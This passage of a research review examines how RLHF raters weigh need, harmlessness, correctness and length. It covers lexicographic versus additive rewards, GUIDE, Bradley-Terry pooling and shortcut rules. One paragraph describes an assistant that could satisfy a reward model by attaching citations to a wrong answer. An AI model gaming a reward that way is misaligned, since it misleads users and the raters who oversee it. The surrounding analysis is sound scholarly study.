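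The fitted probabilities support a weaker claim. The tolerance on the first reward is 0.8944 and each day of need is worth 0.0139, so a gap in need of about 64 days has an even chance of counting as significant. With a gap of 65 days and 300 days of benefit favoring the other patient, LORI gives the needier patient about a 49% chance of being preferred, compared with 16% under the single reward. This chance hardly falls further as the benefit grows, as it should if need takes priority. But it reaches 90% only when the gap in need is more than 220 days.

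The order that LORI found, need before benefit, agrees with American practice. The system offers livers to the sickest patients first, and clinicians may then turn one down to wait for another that would benefit their patient more. This agreement is reassuring, but it also means that the two priorities may belong to different decision makers. LORI describes the combined result, which may not match how any one person involved would rank need and benefit.

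### Asking about rules as well as options

LORI learns priorities but does not choose which questions to ask. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) present a system that does choose its questions and keeps explicit rules alongside an additive utility. They test it on advice about investment portfolios.

GUIDE represents an investor's utility as a weighted sum of dimensions such as risk tolerance. It keeps 200 sample sets of weights, each with its own probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem after every answer.

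The rules cover preferences that weights express badly, such as "nothing above 40% risk" or "if fees are high, I need higher returns". A hard rule removes every portfolio that breaks it from the final recommendation. A soft rule lowers the probability of samples that conflict with it, and lowers it further if the investor seems sure of the rule. GUIDE demotes a hard rule if the investor keeps choosing options that violate it.

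GUIDE can ask the investor to compare two portfolios, say which of two dimensions matters more, or confirm a rule. It can also learn from free text. It scores each type of question by how much it is expected to reduce the entropy over possible rankings of the portfolios, then adjusts the scores, for example to penalise types that have recently achieved little. The entropy is over rankings rather than rules, so a question about a rule has value only if the answer could change the ranking.

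The test used five simulated investors, 75 portfolios and 50 runs of 15 questions. The measure was regret, the utility an investor loses by taking the recommended portfolio instead of the best one. GUIDE's average regret fell from 0.278 after the first question to 0.038 after the fifth, when two earlier systems were still at 0.560 and 0.461.

Questions about rules probably contributed little to GUIDE's results. A version that asked only for comparisons, with the same background data and the same method for discovering relevant dimensions, was already at 0.042 after five questions. It was at 0.027 after 15, by which point the full system had risen back to 0.081. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of less-used types looked informative but worsened estimates that were already good.

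All five investors had linear hidden utilities, so GUIDE had no non-compensatory rule to recover, even for a cautious retiree whose description included explicit limits on risk. GUIDE addresses several parts of the problem with adaptive questions, a common scale for different question types, and a place to store requirements, but the experiment can't show whether it finds a requirement when one exists. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

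*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested a looser version of the same idea. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their judgements on new cases. In one task, people decided which email addresses a program should accept. This is close to a conjunctive rule, since an address has to satisfy every requirement. Across the three tasks, the conversations were often more informative than instructions or labels that people wrote themselves. But GPT-4 chose its questions by following a prompt, without calculating entropy, and was scored on how well it predicted each person's answers. The experiment shows that conversation can reveal requirements useful for prediction, but it doesn't identify the rule behind them.

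No one appears to have published a test of selecting questions by expected posterior entropy over non-compensatory rules and then training a language model on the answers.

### What raters of AI answers seem to reward

The value of such a test would depend partly on whether people who judge AI answers use these rules, and written instructions don't necessarily make them do so. Under the guidelines in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for automated judges, raters compare two responses separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety. They then choose the best response overall, meaning the most helpful and satisfactory for the user. The guidelines give no order of priority, so raters have to decide for themselves whether an unsafe answer can still be best overall because it is more relevant.

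Separate verdicts on safety and other qualities could help a developer tell whether a rater has a veto on harm or makes trade-offs. When the safer answer is worse in every other respect, a rater with a veto would nearly always choose it overall, while a rater who makes trade-offs would choose it more often if its other faults are small.

Most studies instead estimate the average effect of each feature, and length stands out in several of them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. The survey had no question about length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text and varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning votes on a French website where users compare anonymous chatbots,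 though many of the effects of formatting, length and language overlapped.

Other datasets show weaker patterns. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average of 956 characters for preferred answers and 940 for rejected ones, and finds that refusals do little to distinguish the two groups. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset on long answers to questions, an additive model of rubric scores predicted people's preferences with 68% accuracy, compared with 69% for the best language model.

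These results are compatible with vetoes as well as trade-offs. Suppose a rater never accepts a harmful answer, and both answers are harmless in 95 pairs out of 100. The rater must decide those 95 on other features, such as length or format, and a regression will show strong effects of both. Averaging across raters can also obscure a veto. If refusals lower scores by 2 points on average, every rater may be subtracting 2 points, or one rater in 20 may be subtracting 40 and the rest nothing.

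The effect of length may not be a trade-off in the usual sense. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that people tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large. A rater who followed this pattern strictly might prefer 200 words to 100 and 300 to 200, but 100 to 300. No single score can represent this cycle. But the pattern was weak and came from many pairs and raters, so it may not describe any individual rater.

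*JudgmentBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence against a strict rule that puts quality first. Its better answers were usually longer, so in 300 comparisons the researchers rewrote the worse answer to be the longer one. They estimate that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. For example, if people had chosen the better answer 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 points above chance would be linked to length. Raters who always put quality first and could see the difference would not have changed their choices, though they might have if many of the differences in quality fell within their tolerance.

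*JudgmentBench* also found that when people scored answers on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. If ties on different criteria were independent, a lexicographic rater would reach the fourth criterion in about 42% of comparisons. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few ranked rewards are usually enough because later ones matter only when all the earlier ones tie, but this argument is weaker when ties are so common.

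### Attributes that a developer has to infer

A car survey can list a car's price and engine, but a developer needs a person or another model to judge whether an answer is correct or harmless.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) gives a language model the request, both answers and the rater's choice, and has it infer which features probably led to that choice. This is a risky way to learn raters' rules because the model is given the choice and can produce a plausible reason for it, whether or not the rater used that reason.

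*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) looks for features in the differences between answers, then uses a regression to estimate how each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. It also shows why a language model is a poor substitute for human raters. People and models agreed about 70% of the time on a general dataset, but only about 30% on two collections of Reddit posts. For example, Reddit users tended to like replies that pointed to outside resources, while the model strongly disfavored them.

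Errors in the inferred attributes can make a strict priority look like a trade-off. Take a rater who never errs and ranks harmlessness, correctness and brevity in that order. Suppose each label for harmlessness has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the other labels are always right. The rater will then pick the first answer in these pairs at the following rates:

- 99% for a pair labelled 111 and 000
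- 90% for a pair labelled 100 and 000
- 81% for a pair labelled 100 and 011

The true rule would give 100% in all three cases. When two responses tie on harmlessness but are wrongly labeled as different, the rater decides by correctness and brevity, so these seem to count even when the labels differ on harmlessness. The choices then look like those of a noisy rater who weighs all three attributes.

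The label "harmful" may be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data, and the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. People may also agree on a label but mean different things by it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both may be perfectly consistent.

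Even with good labels, a developer can't vary the attributes of a text independently. Asking about 100 against 011 requires one answer that is harmless, wrong and long, and another that is harmful, correct and short. Correcting an answer often makes it longer, and removing harmful details may make it less correct. *JudgmentBench* had to generate new text to reverse the lengths, and cautions that length and quality may be inherently related, so the effect of length need not be a bias. A question chosen for its information gain is as informative as predicted only if the texts match their intended profiles.

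### Pooling raters with different priorities

Developers usually fit one reward to the answers of many raters. Suppose 60% of raters put harmlessness first and 40% put correctness first, and none makes mistakes. When they compare 100 with 010, 60% pick the harmless answer. Bradley-Terry explains this by setting the weight on harmlessness above the weight on correctness by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

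Each rater in the group has an absolute priority, and the 0.405 gap reflects only the share of raters who hold each one. For a single rater, the same gap would mean a slight preference for harmlessness that a small advantage elsewhere could reverse. If the developer recruits a new group with the shares reversed, the gap becomes −0.405, even though no rater's priority has changed.

An assistant that maximises this reward will choose 100 over 010 every time, although 40% of the raters would always choose 010. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the Bradley-Terry model becomes an assumption about social choice once raters differ. Training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it also leaves unspecified whose preferences count.

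The developer can detect the mixture by adding brevity to either answer. Raters in this group ignore brevity when the answers differ on their first priority, so the harmless answer still wins 60% of the time in 100 against 011 and in 101 against 010. A single Bradley-Terry rater with the same gap of 0.405 and a weight of 1 on brevity would pick the harmless answer 36% of the time in the first pair and 80% in the second.

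That test rules out a single additive rater, but a group of consistent raters with different priorities can still look like one rater whose priorities change at random, as in elimination by aspects. The developer can tell these cases apart only if the data show which answers came from the same person. In the group, a rater who favours harmlessness in one such pair always favours it in the next. A single rater who puts harmlessness first on a random 60% of occasions would favour the same attribute in two pairs only 52% of the time.

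### Requirements that save time

Even if a developer overcomes these difficulties and learns that a rater rejects every option with a certain property, the rejection may not reflect what the rater values.

In Dzyabura's car survey, the fitted rules had 77% of people screening out cars priced at $12,000, 46% screening out cars at $22,000, and 61% screening out cars at $32,000. Presumably few of these people would rather pay $32,000 than $12,000 for the same car. Dzyabura attributes the 77% to the saving in search effort described earlier, so these buyers might still accept a top-of-the-line Lexus at $12,000.

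Suppose looking into a car takes time that a buyer values at $50, and one in 100 cars priced at $12,000 is a bargain that would leave the buyer $2,000 better off. Looking into one of these cars brings an expected gain of only $20, so it makes sense to skip all of them, even though the buyer would gladly own the bargain.

Raters may use these rules as shortcuts. A rater with a quota might reject every answer that cites no sources, because such answers are often wrong and checking them takes too long. If the reward model treats sources as a requirement, an assistant can satisfy it by adding citations to a wrong answer. The shortcut worked on the answers the rater used to see, but training changes what the assistant writes. A rater who rejects any answer that helps with fraud probably isn't trying to save time, and a reward that lets excellent writing make up for helping with fraud misrepresents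 that rater's preferences.

Consistency checks don't distinguish the two cases. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated later and when it is reworded. This can identify answers that don't reflect a real preference, but a buyer who always skips cheap cars would pass both checks.

A better test removes the reason for the shortcut. The developer could show the rater an answer without sources, say that an expert has verified it, and ask for a new judgement. GUIDE comes close to this when a portfolio ranks highly but breaks a rule the investor has stated. It asks whether the rule is absolute or only a tendency, so the investor has to consider a specific attractive exception, much like the $12,000 Lexus.

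### What the reward model should encode

One view is that the reward model should encode the rule as raters apply it. Raters may have good reasons that they can't explain, and a developer who reinterprets a firm refusal as a shortcut can use the same argument to dismiss any inconvenient judgement. Developers also need the applied rule to predict choices. Dzyabura's car company needed to know that people would skip a cheap car, whatever they might have thought after a test drive.

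The opposing view is that the reward model should encode what raters would want if they knew the facts and had reflected on them. Raters use shortcuts because their time and information are limited. An assistant that has checked its answer thoroughly has no reason to follow a rule that the rater adopted because checking was too slow.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) suggests that how to use raters' judgements depends on why the developer collects them. The raters' role may be to extend the designers' own judgement to more cases, to provide evidence about some fact, or to exercise authority on behalf of the public. The paper recommends splitting rating tasks into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for each.

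How a developer should treat a non-compensatory rule depends on the raters' role. If raters provide evidence about whether an answer is correct, rejecting it for lack of sources introduces an error that the developer should correct for. If raters extend the designers' judgement about safety, the designers can state in the instructions that safety comes first rather than infer a priority from the raters' choices. If raters have authority over what is acceptable, their veto should count even when the developer thinks it unwise, but their authority is a weaker reason to preserve a shortcut they would drop if they knew more.

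When the developer can't find out whether a rule is a shortcut or a value, the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the developer treats a shortcut as a value, the assistant will withhold some good answers, such as correct ones without sources. The opposite mistake lets the assistant give answers that raters would never accept. That is clearly worse when the request is for help with fraud, so the developer should keep that veto until there is evidence against it. For missing sources, withholding good answers may well be worse.
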